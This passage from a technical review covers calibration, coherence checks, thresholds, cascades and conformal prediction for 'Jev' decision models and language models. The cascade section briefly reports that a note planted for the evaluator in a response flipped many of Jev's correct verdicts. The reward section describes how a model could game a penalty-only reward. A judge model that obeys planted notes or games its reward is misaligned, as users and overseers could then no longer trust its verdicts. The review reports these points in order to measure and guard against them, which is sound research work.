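They also checked whether something other than coherence could explain Jev's lead:

| Pairs compared | Jev | Qwen, first token |
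|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Jev's two runs averaged | 0.063 | 0.293 |
| Both systems gave the label a similar probability | 0.028 | 0.257 |
| Without "contradiction" and "negative" | 0.057 | 0.385 |
| Qwen put at least 0.8 of its probability on "yes" and "no" | 0.064 | 0.292 |

The third row matters because probabilities near 0 and 1 can make a system look coherent. The fourth row leaves out labels whose negation is a double negative, such as "not negative". Nineteen of the biomedical items appear in a public test suite, so Jev may have been tuned on them, but its lead on those items was about the same as on the others.

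Jev did worse when the check involved three labels. Exactly one label applies to each item, so Jev's separate probabilities for the three should sum to 1. They summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. The average probability was 0.380 instead of 1/3, an excess of 0.047 per label. That excess accounts for most of Jev's tendency to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to more than 1. A company that asks Jev a separate question about each label and adds up the answers would therefore overcount.

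Jev's contradictions were largest where its answers were least certain. The average gap was 0.142 when its probability for the label was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 from 0.5. The contradictions are therefore most likely to affect classifications that use a threshold near 0.5.

The study used only one wording of each negation. Li and colleagues described the same event in two ways, "not X" and "either Y or Z", and Jev's answers differed by 0.060, nearly as much as its negation gap, so some of what they measured may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. The comparison also covers only one language model, without reasoning, so it doesn't show that Jev is more coherent than language models in general.

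### Absolute and relative questions

TypeSafe's documentation, as Li and colleagues summarize it, warns that answers to separate questions may not be consistent with each other. It describes a yes-or-no question as absolute and a multiple-choice question as relative to its options.

Some coherence checks count a difference between question formats as a contradiction when it isn't one. If someone submits an invoice through a hotel's review form, a model can score both labels near 0 on separate yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question assumes that one label is correct, so its scores can differ from the yes-or-no scores without contradicting them.

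Li and colleagues reply that every question in their test defined the three labels and stated that exactly one applies. The absolute and relative answers should then be equal, but Jev's differed by 0.091 on average. If the formats differed only because one is relative, rescaling the three yes-or-no probabilities to sum to 1 should remove the gap, but in their data the gap was still 0.096 after rescaling. The objection also doesn't apply to the negation check, which compares two yes-or-no questions.

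There is further evidence that the option list does more than set the scale. If it only set the scale, adding an irrelevant option would leave the ratio between the others unchanged. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested this on Jev in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a preregistered study with almost 300,000 calls that concentrated on inputs where the right label had a serious rival. Adding an unrelated option that took at most 0.1% of the probability typically shifted the odds between the right label and its rival enough to turn an even split into about 55 to 45. With 255 options, most of them unrelated, an even split would become about 73 to 27.

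Asking one yes-or-no question per option almost eliminated this effect, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking the multiple-choice question. Multiple choice is therefore better for finding the best label, though yes-or-no questions have an advantage when comparing probabilities across different option lists.

### What a contradiction reveals about accuracy

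A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong. For the claim with 0.7 and 0.6, the errors in the two numbers add up to at least 0.3, whatever the correct probability is. The check doesn't show which number is further off.

Coherence, on the other hand, is only weak evidence of accuracy. A program that answers 1/3 to every single-label question and 2/3 to every negation passes all of Li and colleagues' checks without reading the input. Feng tested a similar program that spreads its probability evenly over the options. It scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, while the 21 language models scored between 56.5 and 83.9. Its accuracy was 39.8%, the same as guessing.

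Simple arithmetic can also make answers coherent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) gives a formula for the single price that a trader would settle on when given two contradictory prices. If a model assigns 0.7 to "supported" and 0.6 to "not supported", the formula changes these to 0.56 and 0.44. The new probabilities sum to 1, but the adjustment adds no information about the claim.

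Among real models, the more coherent ones tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 related events concerning a stock's next-day return. Incoherence, measured by guaranteed profit, ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Better models may simply do better on both measures, so making a model more coherent wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate. Coherence also depended on the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence nearly vanished when it got all 14 questions in one request, and increased when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

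Knowing whether contradictions mark a model's mistakes is more useful to someone who has already chosen the model. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this on seven recent models by comparing a model's direct answer with one calculated from its answers to related questions. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 that a news source is careful, and a probability that the source's report is true of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it isn't. The probability that the report is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps between the direct and calculated answers of under two percentage points.

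Within every model, larger gaps between the direct and assembled answers went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Potash notes that part of this is automatic, because two answers can't be far apart and both close to the truth. The direct answer was usually the worse one for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the assembled answer was usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company therefore can't adopt a general rule about which answer to trust.

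*Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result, for three models called JevK5 rather than TypeSafe's hosted Jev. Each model judged whether a response contained made-up information by answering two questions, one about errors and one about factual correctness. When one wrong decision and one right decision were picked at random, the wrong one had the larger gap between its two answers 91% of the time. By asking one extra question per case, a company could find the cases with a large gap and send them to a reviewer. It should first test whether the gap adds anything to the confidence score it already has, because in the study by Li and colleagues, Jev's gaps were largest where its confidence was lowest.

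The way confidence is measured can also hide contradictions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared confidence on two-step questions, such as where a film's director was born, with confidence on the second step alone, once the prompt had named the director. The full question can't be easier, so confidence on it shouldn't be higher. For a Qwen reasoning model, confidence measured by agreement among 16 samples was higher on the full question 31% of the time. Stated confidence was higher only 4.9% of the time, but mainly because nearly all the scores were close to 1. On another set of questions, the stated confidences for different answers to the same question should have totaled at most 1, but exceeded that by about 5 on average.

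Adding up labels can also hide contradictions. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compared probabilities for narrow labels with those for the broader categories that contain them. Suppose a model classifying a ticket gives "late refund" 0.40 and "wrong charge" 0.20 when asked directly, but 0.20 and 0.40 when it first chooses the category "billing" and then a label within it. Both methods give "billing" a total of 0.60, so a check on the category passes, even though they would send the ticket to different people.

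## Correcting scores and deciding when to act on them

When a model's confidence scores don't match its accuracy, a developer can correct the scores or choose a threshold that allows for the error. Some corrections use only the model's own output, others need labeled cases, and a few require retraining the model.

### Corrections that need no labels

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao and colleagues measured a model's built-in preference for a label by giving it an input with no content, such as "N/A". They then divided the probabilities for each real input by those for the blank one and rescaled the results to sum to 1. With invented numbers for the inbox company:

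| | High risk | Not high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Blank message | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Real message | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Real divided by blank | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| Rescaled | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The verdict changes to "high risk" because the message made that label more probable than it was for a blank message.

A later variant replaces the blank input with the model's average probabilities over real inputs. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) points out that both versions assume the preference is a bias and not useful information. The variant also assumes that no label dominates the inputs, which is false for the inbox because threats are rare. If the model gives "high risk" an average probability of 0.02, dividing by the averages and renormalizing raises a harmless message's "high risk" probability from 0.05 to 0.72.

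AnyJev, the Nokia tool, uses this variant by default. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says that the variant lowers accuracy when one label is far more common than the others. AnyJev raises the average to the power 0.75 before dividing, which removes only part of the preference and would still leave the harmless message at 0.49.

AnyJev corrects for position by putting each option in every position in the list and averaging the logarithms of its probabilities. Suppose "high risk" gets 0.70 when it is listed first and 0.40 when it is listed second. After averaging and rescaling, its probability is 0.56. If each position adds a fixed amount to an option's raw score, averaging removes the effect exactly, because every option receives each position's amount once.

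Zhang and colleagues tested the rotations on eleven open models. On two tasks with 20 labels, reversing the label list changed about 33% of verdicts before averaging. After averaging, reversing the list changed 14% of verdicts on banking requests and 18% on newsgroup posts, and accuracy rose by 7.2 and 5.9 points, respectively. With only two labels, averaging removed the order effect completely but did not clearly improve accuracy.

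Rotating the options leaves some order effect in longer lists because it never changes which options are neighbors. *IJev* (2026) counts (K − 1)! circular arrangements of *K* options, and rotating a list covers only one of them. Sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them would at least give the same answer however the caller ordered them. Rotation also takes one pass through the model per option, so a 20-label task takes 20 passes.

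Neither correction improved calibration much. Together they lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.251 to 0.223 on the banking task but raised it from 0.276 to 0.285 on the newsgroup task.

Averaging over orders can improve how well a score identifies mistakes, but only for some models. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two responses, then repeated each question with the responses swapped. Averaging the two orders raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro but made almost no difference for Jev (0.863 and 0.858). When swapping the responses reversed the verdict, Gemini's confidence was 0.90 or more in over half of cases, compared with 3 of 95 for Jev, so Jev's scores already identified most of its unstable verdicts.

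### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

With labeled cases, a developer can fit a correction to the observed errors. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's raw scores by a number *T*, as the temperature setting does during sampling, but it applies the division after the model has chosen its label, so the verdict stays the same. For two labels:

corrected log-odds = log-odds / T

A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by *T* = 2 gives 1.47, a probability of 0.81. The developer picks the *T* that minimizes the average logarithmic penalty on the labeled cases. AnyJev fits *T* on 100 to 500 labeled cases, and in the same tests this lowered ECE on the banking task from 0.223 to 0.088.

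A temperature can only move scores towards or away from an even split. It leaves 0.50 where it is, so it can't repair a model that overestimates how common threats are. *Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, adds a constant:

corrected log-odds = a + b × log-odds

| Original probability of "high risk" | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = −2, b = 1 |
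|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Rafe and Das fitted a line of this form to Jev's crash-report probabilities. Tang and Zheng report that recalibration cut the error in that study by a factor of 3.3 on held-out data.

*Isotonic regression* fits the step function that is closest to the data and never decreases, without assuming a particular formula. Suppose a model has 100 verdicts at each of four scores, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and they are right 55%, 65%, 61% and 85% of the time. Accuracy falls between 0.70 and 0.80, so the method merges those two groups and gives both a score of 0.63. It can fit irregular patterns, but it needs more labels than a method with a fixed formula, because with a few dozen cases many of the steps would be noise.

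All three methods are *monotone* when applied to one label's probability (with *b* above zero), which means they never move a case with a higher score below a case with a lower one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so temperature and Platt scaling leave it unchanged. A monotone correction also can't add threshold levels. If 500 messages all have a score of 0.95, they will all have the same corrected score, and isotonic regression can create further ties by merging groups. A developer whose scores rank cases badly or have low granularity needs a different readout.

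As a small exception, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by their top probability when there are three or more labels. At *T* = 0.5, the top probability rises from 0.60 to 0.69 for a case with probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.00, but from 0.58 to 0.79 for a case with 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

A correction fitted on too few cases, or on the wrong ones, can make scores worse. Li and colleagues fitted separate temperatures for Jev on three benchmarks and got 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45. On new cases from the same benchmarks, the logarithmic penalty improved on HaluEval but got worse on RewardBench and JudgeBench, where they had only 64 and 32 pairs for fitting. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) found that temperature scaling helped overconfident models but raised ECE from 0.065 to 0.089 in one case. Its method never uses a temperature below 1, so the correction can lower confidence but not raise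 it.

### Using the solved cases in the prompt

A few-shot prompt already contains some labeled cases. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, use them to correct the model's confidence on the new case:

1. The model reads the solved cases in order and predicts each label before it sees the answer.
2. For each prediction, the method records the two highest probabilities, whether the previous prediction was right, and how much probability the model had given to the previous correct label.
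3. CalibFormer, a separate model with 0.61 million parameters, reads this record and estimates the chance that the prediction for the new case is right.

If the model gave 95% confidence on each solved case but got half of them wrong, CalibFormer can learn to lower the model's next 95%. CalibFormer doesn't use the text of the cases, so Dhar and colleagues could train it once, on three language models and ten classification tasks, and apply it to others. They tested it on four models and eight tasks that were not used in training. The table gives average ECE with randomly chosen solved cases and the better of two ways to fit a temperature to them. Gemini's figures cover four of the tasks.

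| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

A single temperature removes about two-thirds of the error in the two worst-calibrated models, so most of their improvement comes from making any correction at all. Dividing out a label preference estimated from the solved cases did not help. On Phi-4-mini it raised ECE to 0.278, perhaps because a few random cases give a poor estimate of the preference.

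Dhar and colleagues found that with so few examples, isotonic regression had an average ECE of 0.111, much worse than CalibFormer's 0.054. Their method can also slightly worsen the calibration of a model that was already well calibrated. On one Amazon reviews task, it raised Qwen's ECE from 0.049 to 0.054, though temperature scaling raised it further, to 0.070. CalibFormer needs the label probabilities, which many providers hide, but estimating them from 20 samples also worked on Phi-4-mini.

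### Training for calibrated confidence

To counter the overconfidence that comes from rewarding only right answers, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty based on the Brier score. The model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 1, its expected reward is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If it states 0.70, its expected reward is 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49, the highest possible for that answer.

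The first term of the reward is necessary because, with the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With both terms, the best expected reward for an answer with a chance *p* of being right is *p*², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating *p* as its confidence.

TypeSafe hasn't published the reward behind its Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a proper scoring rule. Laya's developers say they used proper scoring rules. According to Tang and Zheng, a third party trained a small Qwen model with the kind of reward that the name of TypeSafe's method suggests, and the model's macro-F1 rose by about eight points. Larger models without this training still did better. The result concerns accuracy, so it can't show how much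 of Jev's calibration comes from the reward and how much from Jev's size or data.

Jev's scores can be very well calibrated. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 decision models and several ordinary language models on choosing the better of two responses. Jev 1.14 had the lowest ECE, 0.019, while the ordinary models' ECEs ranged from 0.038 to 0.087. These figures pool several benchmarks, so overconfidence on some may have canceled out underconfidence on others.

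### Deriving a threshold from costs

Given calibrated probabilities, the best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a message is a threat, *C_fp* the cost of a false alarm and *C_fn* the cost of a missed threat. Alerting security has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and filing the message has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Alerting is cheaper when:

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

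If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for an alert is 1/21, or about 0.048. A message with a 0.10 probability of being a threat should therefore set off an alert, even though the model's verdict is "not high risk" with 0.90 confidence. The common default of 0.50 is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Miscalibrated scores can make this threshold a poor choice. If the inbox model's scores were wrong in the same way as Jev's were on crash reports, only about 4 in 1,000 messages with a score of 0.05 would be threats. Alerting on 1,000 such messages would produce about 996 false alarms, while filing them would miss about 4 threats, which is as bad as 80 false alarms. The company should instead alert when the raw score exceeds about 0.21, the score at which 1 in 21 messages would be a threat.

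An overconfident model causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the scores need a temperature of 2. A message scored 0.01 then has a 9% chance of being a threat, but the company files it because 0.01 is below 0.048. Filing 1,000 of these messages costs about 1,830 units, twice as much as alerting on all of them. With a threshold of 0.50, this kind of overconfidence wouldn't change any decisions, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.50. Calibration errors near 0 and 1 therefore matter most when the two costs are very unequal.

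A company with enough labeled cases can skip the formula and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on those cases. This works even if the scores are miscalibrated, but when threats are 1% of messages, 1,000 labeled messages contain only about ten threats.

A third choice is to send the message to a reviewer. Suppose this costs 0.3 units and the reviewer is always right. Filing then has the lowest expected cost when *p* is below 0.015, alerting when *p* is above 0.70, and review in between. If the reviewer misses 10% of threats, the expected cost of review rises to 0.3 + 2*p*, and the upper limit for review drops from 0.70 to 0.23.

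Kourtis and Xilouris add response time to this calculation. They show that escalating to a language model helps only if it can answer before the deadline and is more accurate than the first model in the cases where the first model is unsure. On their hardware, a model with 8 billion parameters couldn't write a free-text answer within one second, so when a decision was due sooner than that, their software had to act on the first verdict or fall back on a safe default.

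### Escalating to a stronger model

A *cascade* uses a cheap model's verdict when that model's confidence is high, and a stronger, more expensive model's verdict otherwise. Li and colleagues tested a cascade that started with Jev 1.13 and escalated to GPT-6 Astra. Jev judged each pair of responses in both orders, and the cascade accepted its choice if the averaged probability was at least 0.90. They chose this threshold on 96 pairs and then kept it fixed. RewardBench mostly contains ordinary preferences, while JudgeBench often requires checking whether an answer is correct.

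| New pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41% |

The first version of the study, in September 2026, had only 510 new pairs. On those, the cascade scored 92.5% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%, and the cascade cost 57% as much. The overall result improved mainly because the mix of cases changed. JudgeBench supplied about half of the original pairs but only 17% of the larger set. A company can therefore best estimate its savings from the row that most resembles its own work.

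The cascade can beat GPT-6 because the two models make different mistakes, but its lead on RewardBench may partly reflect errors in the labels. A member of the team reviewed 29 RewardBench pairs on which only one of the two models matched the label, without seeing which model had made which choice. The reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 17 pairs and with Jev on 5.

The threshold has to suit both the task and the stronger model. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the stronger model, the same selection rule, which allowed a loss of two points, gave a threshold of 0.70. On new JudgeBench pairs, however, the cascade lost 4.8 points. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to select the threshold came from JudgeBench.

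In a later live test, Li and colleagues used 100 labeled pairs from each of two new workloads and a stricter rule. The rule accepted a threshold only if a pessimistic estimate of the loss was within two points. On 570 new pairs, the cascade and GPT-6 alone both scored 90.2%. The cascade cost 75.5% as much as GPT-6 alone, because with the stricter thresholds it sent about three-quarters of the pairs to GPT-6.

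A cascade can be expensive even when its first model is cheap. When GPT-4.1 mini replaced Jev as the first model, the cascade stayed within a point of GPT-6's accuracy but cost 62% as much as GPT-6 on RewardBench and 98% as much on JudgeBench, because so few of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts met the confidence threshold.

In Subramanian's November study, which used newer models, results again depended on the task. The cascade matched Claude Opus 5.5's 91.7% on LLMBar, a test of instruction following, by escalating 17% of cases. On JudgeBench, it escalated 60% of cases and reached 92.3%, below Opus's 94.4%.

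Escalation offers little protection when the first model is confidently wrong. Li and colleagues found that Jev's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5 on general responses with no reference text to check against, so no threshold could help. Deliberate manipulation is another danger. When Subramanian added a note for the evaluator to the worse of two responses, Jev 1.14 reversed 23.3% of the verdicts it had originally got right. Another decision model, DReX-Max, reversed none of its correct verdicts, so a company can test for this weakness before choosing its first model.

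### When both models make the same mistake

A cascade has the same accuracy as the stronger model on the cases it escalates. It can be more accurate than the stronger model overall only by keeping the first model's verdict on cases that the first model gets right and the stronger one would get wrong. There are few such cases if the two models share most of their mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured this overlap in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, where models rated essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 in total, and checked the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent.

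Those three models are the vendors' faster, cheaper ones. But the same vendors' more expensive models repeated 94.8% of the errors, so paying more for the second model hardly helped. Across all nine sets of texts, the best cascade beat the best single model by only 1.5 points when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the threshold on separate data. On most sets, however, a cascade could match the best language model at less than half its cost.

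These results seem to conflict with those on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. The most likely explanation is that Jev's mistakes were of a different kind there. A model that reasons can find a flaw that Jev missed in a derivation, but extra reasoning won't reveal a grading convention that the instructions left out. Some of Jev's "errors" on the graded ratings may also be reasonable answers, since the human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 that had several ratings. Before building a cascade, a developer should check how many of the first model's confident errors the second one corrects.

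Other studies in Tang and Zheng's audit also found larger savings than accuracy gains. In Ibrahim and Zaki's annotation study, cascades matched the language model alone at 27% to 56% of its cost. In another study, a cascade for AI agents made 72.7% fewer calls to the strong model. On an outside benchmark, however, a cascade that started with a cheap ordinary language model cost less and was no less accurate. Five studies in the audit escalated to another model, but only one made this comparison, so the other four can't show that a typed model was the best first stage.

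### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses labeled cases to give a guarantee about future ones, even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. In its usual form, the software returns a set of labels that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. For support tickets, it could work like this:

1. Take 99 tickets whose correct team is known. For each, subtract the probability that the model gave the correct team from 1. A large result means the model did badly.
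2. Sort the results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.82.
3. For a new ticket, return every team with a probability of at least 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

If the model gives a ticket 0.60 for "billing", 0.35 for "technical" and 0.05 for "sales", the software returns "billing" and "technical". When the software returns only one team, it could send the ticket straight to that team, and it could pass all other tickets to a person. The guarantee holds because the new ticket's result is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when placed among the 99 old ones, so it has at least a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90.

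The guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so a rule that never flags anything in the inbox would satisfy it. The company can avoid this by calibrating only on known threats. It needs at least nine of them to guarantee 90% coverage of threats.

Kourtis and Xilouris used a related method, *conformal risk control*, to decide when software should act on a verdict. With *n* labeled cases and a risk limit *α*, their rule takes the lowest confidence threshold that satisfies:

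(wrong verdicts at or above the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 labeled cases and a 5% limit, this allows at most nine wrong verdicts. With fewer than 19 cases, no threshold qualifies, because the calculated error rate would exceed 5% even with no mistakes. The limit applies to wrong actions as a share of all cases, including those in which the software doesn't act. If it acts on 10% of cases, half of those actions could be wrong without breaking the limit.

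Both methods assume that future cases resemble past ones, in the sense that every ordering of the old and new cases together is equally likely (*exchangeability*). This assumption can fail if a provider replaces its model or customers learn to phrase their threats politely. Kourtis and Xilouris prove that when the cases change, the risk can rise by as much as the total difference between the old and new distributions of confidence and errors.

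Laya took wrong actions on the changed 5G questions even with a properly calibrated threshold, which shows how severe this can be. Its confidence looked the same as before, so nobody could have detected the problem by watching the scores. The software would have had to check that it was asking the question the company had calibrated the threshold for.

### Correcting a measured rate

Someone who wants to know how common threats are needs an accurate total more than accurate individual verdicts. The second inbox model flagged 5.85% of messages when only 1% were threats. If its recall and *specificity* (the share of harmless messages it clears) are known, the company can correct the rate:

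true rate = (flagged rate − (1 − specificity)) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, this is (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.01, or 1%.

For a rare label, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the specificity. If the specificity is really 94.5%, the corrected rate drops to 0.4%, and if it is 95.5%, the rate rises to 1.6%. Measuring specificity on 1,000 harmless messages leaves a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the corrected rate could be anything from below zero to about 2.5%. People could estimate the rate more precisely by labeling 1,000 random messages and counting the threats. If they found ten, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

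The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same in the new messages as in the test, so to compare two countries, the company has to measure the error rates in each.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many model labels with a smaller random sample of human ones:

estimate = model's rate on all cases + (human rate − model's rate) on the human-labeled sample

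Suppose people label 1,000 random messages and find 10 threats, while the model flags 58 of the same messages. The estimate is 5.85% + (1.0% − 5.8%) = 1.05%. This method doesn't require an accurate model or known recall, but an inaccurate model makes the estimate noisier. Here the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the human labels alone, so the company would do better to use only the human labels. Later versions of the method avoid this problem by giving a weak model less weight.

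The method is more useful for common labels. If half the messages had the label and the model were right 90% of the time, 1,000 human labels plus a very large number of model labels would give about as precise an estimate as 2,500 human labels alone.

Any corrected rate should come with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the correction, and calibration figures from small samples should have intervals too. In their checklist for studies of typed decision models, Tang and Zheng ask for confidence intervals or significance tests on the main results, calibration measured on held-out data before and after any correction, and accuracy among the most confident verdicts for each task. They also ask researchers to fix their thresholds on separate data before the final test. All seven papers that they could judge on this last point had done so. Of the 17 papers that used or described a model's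 probabilities as calibrated and gave enough detail to judge, 13 had measured the calibration.
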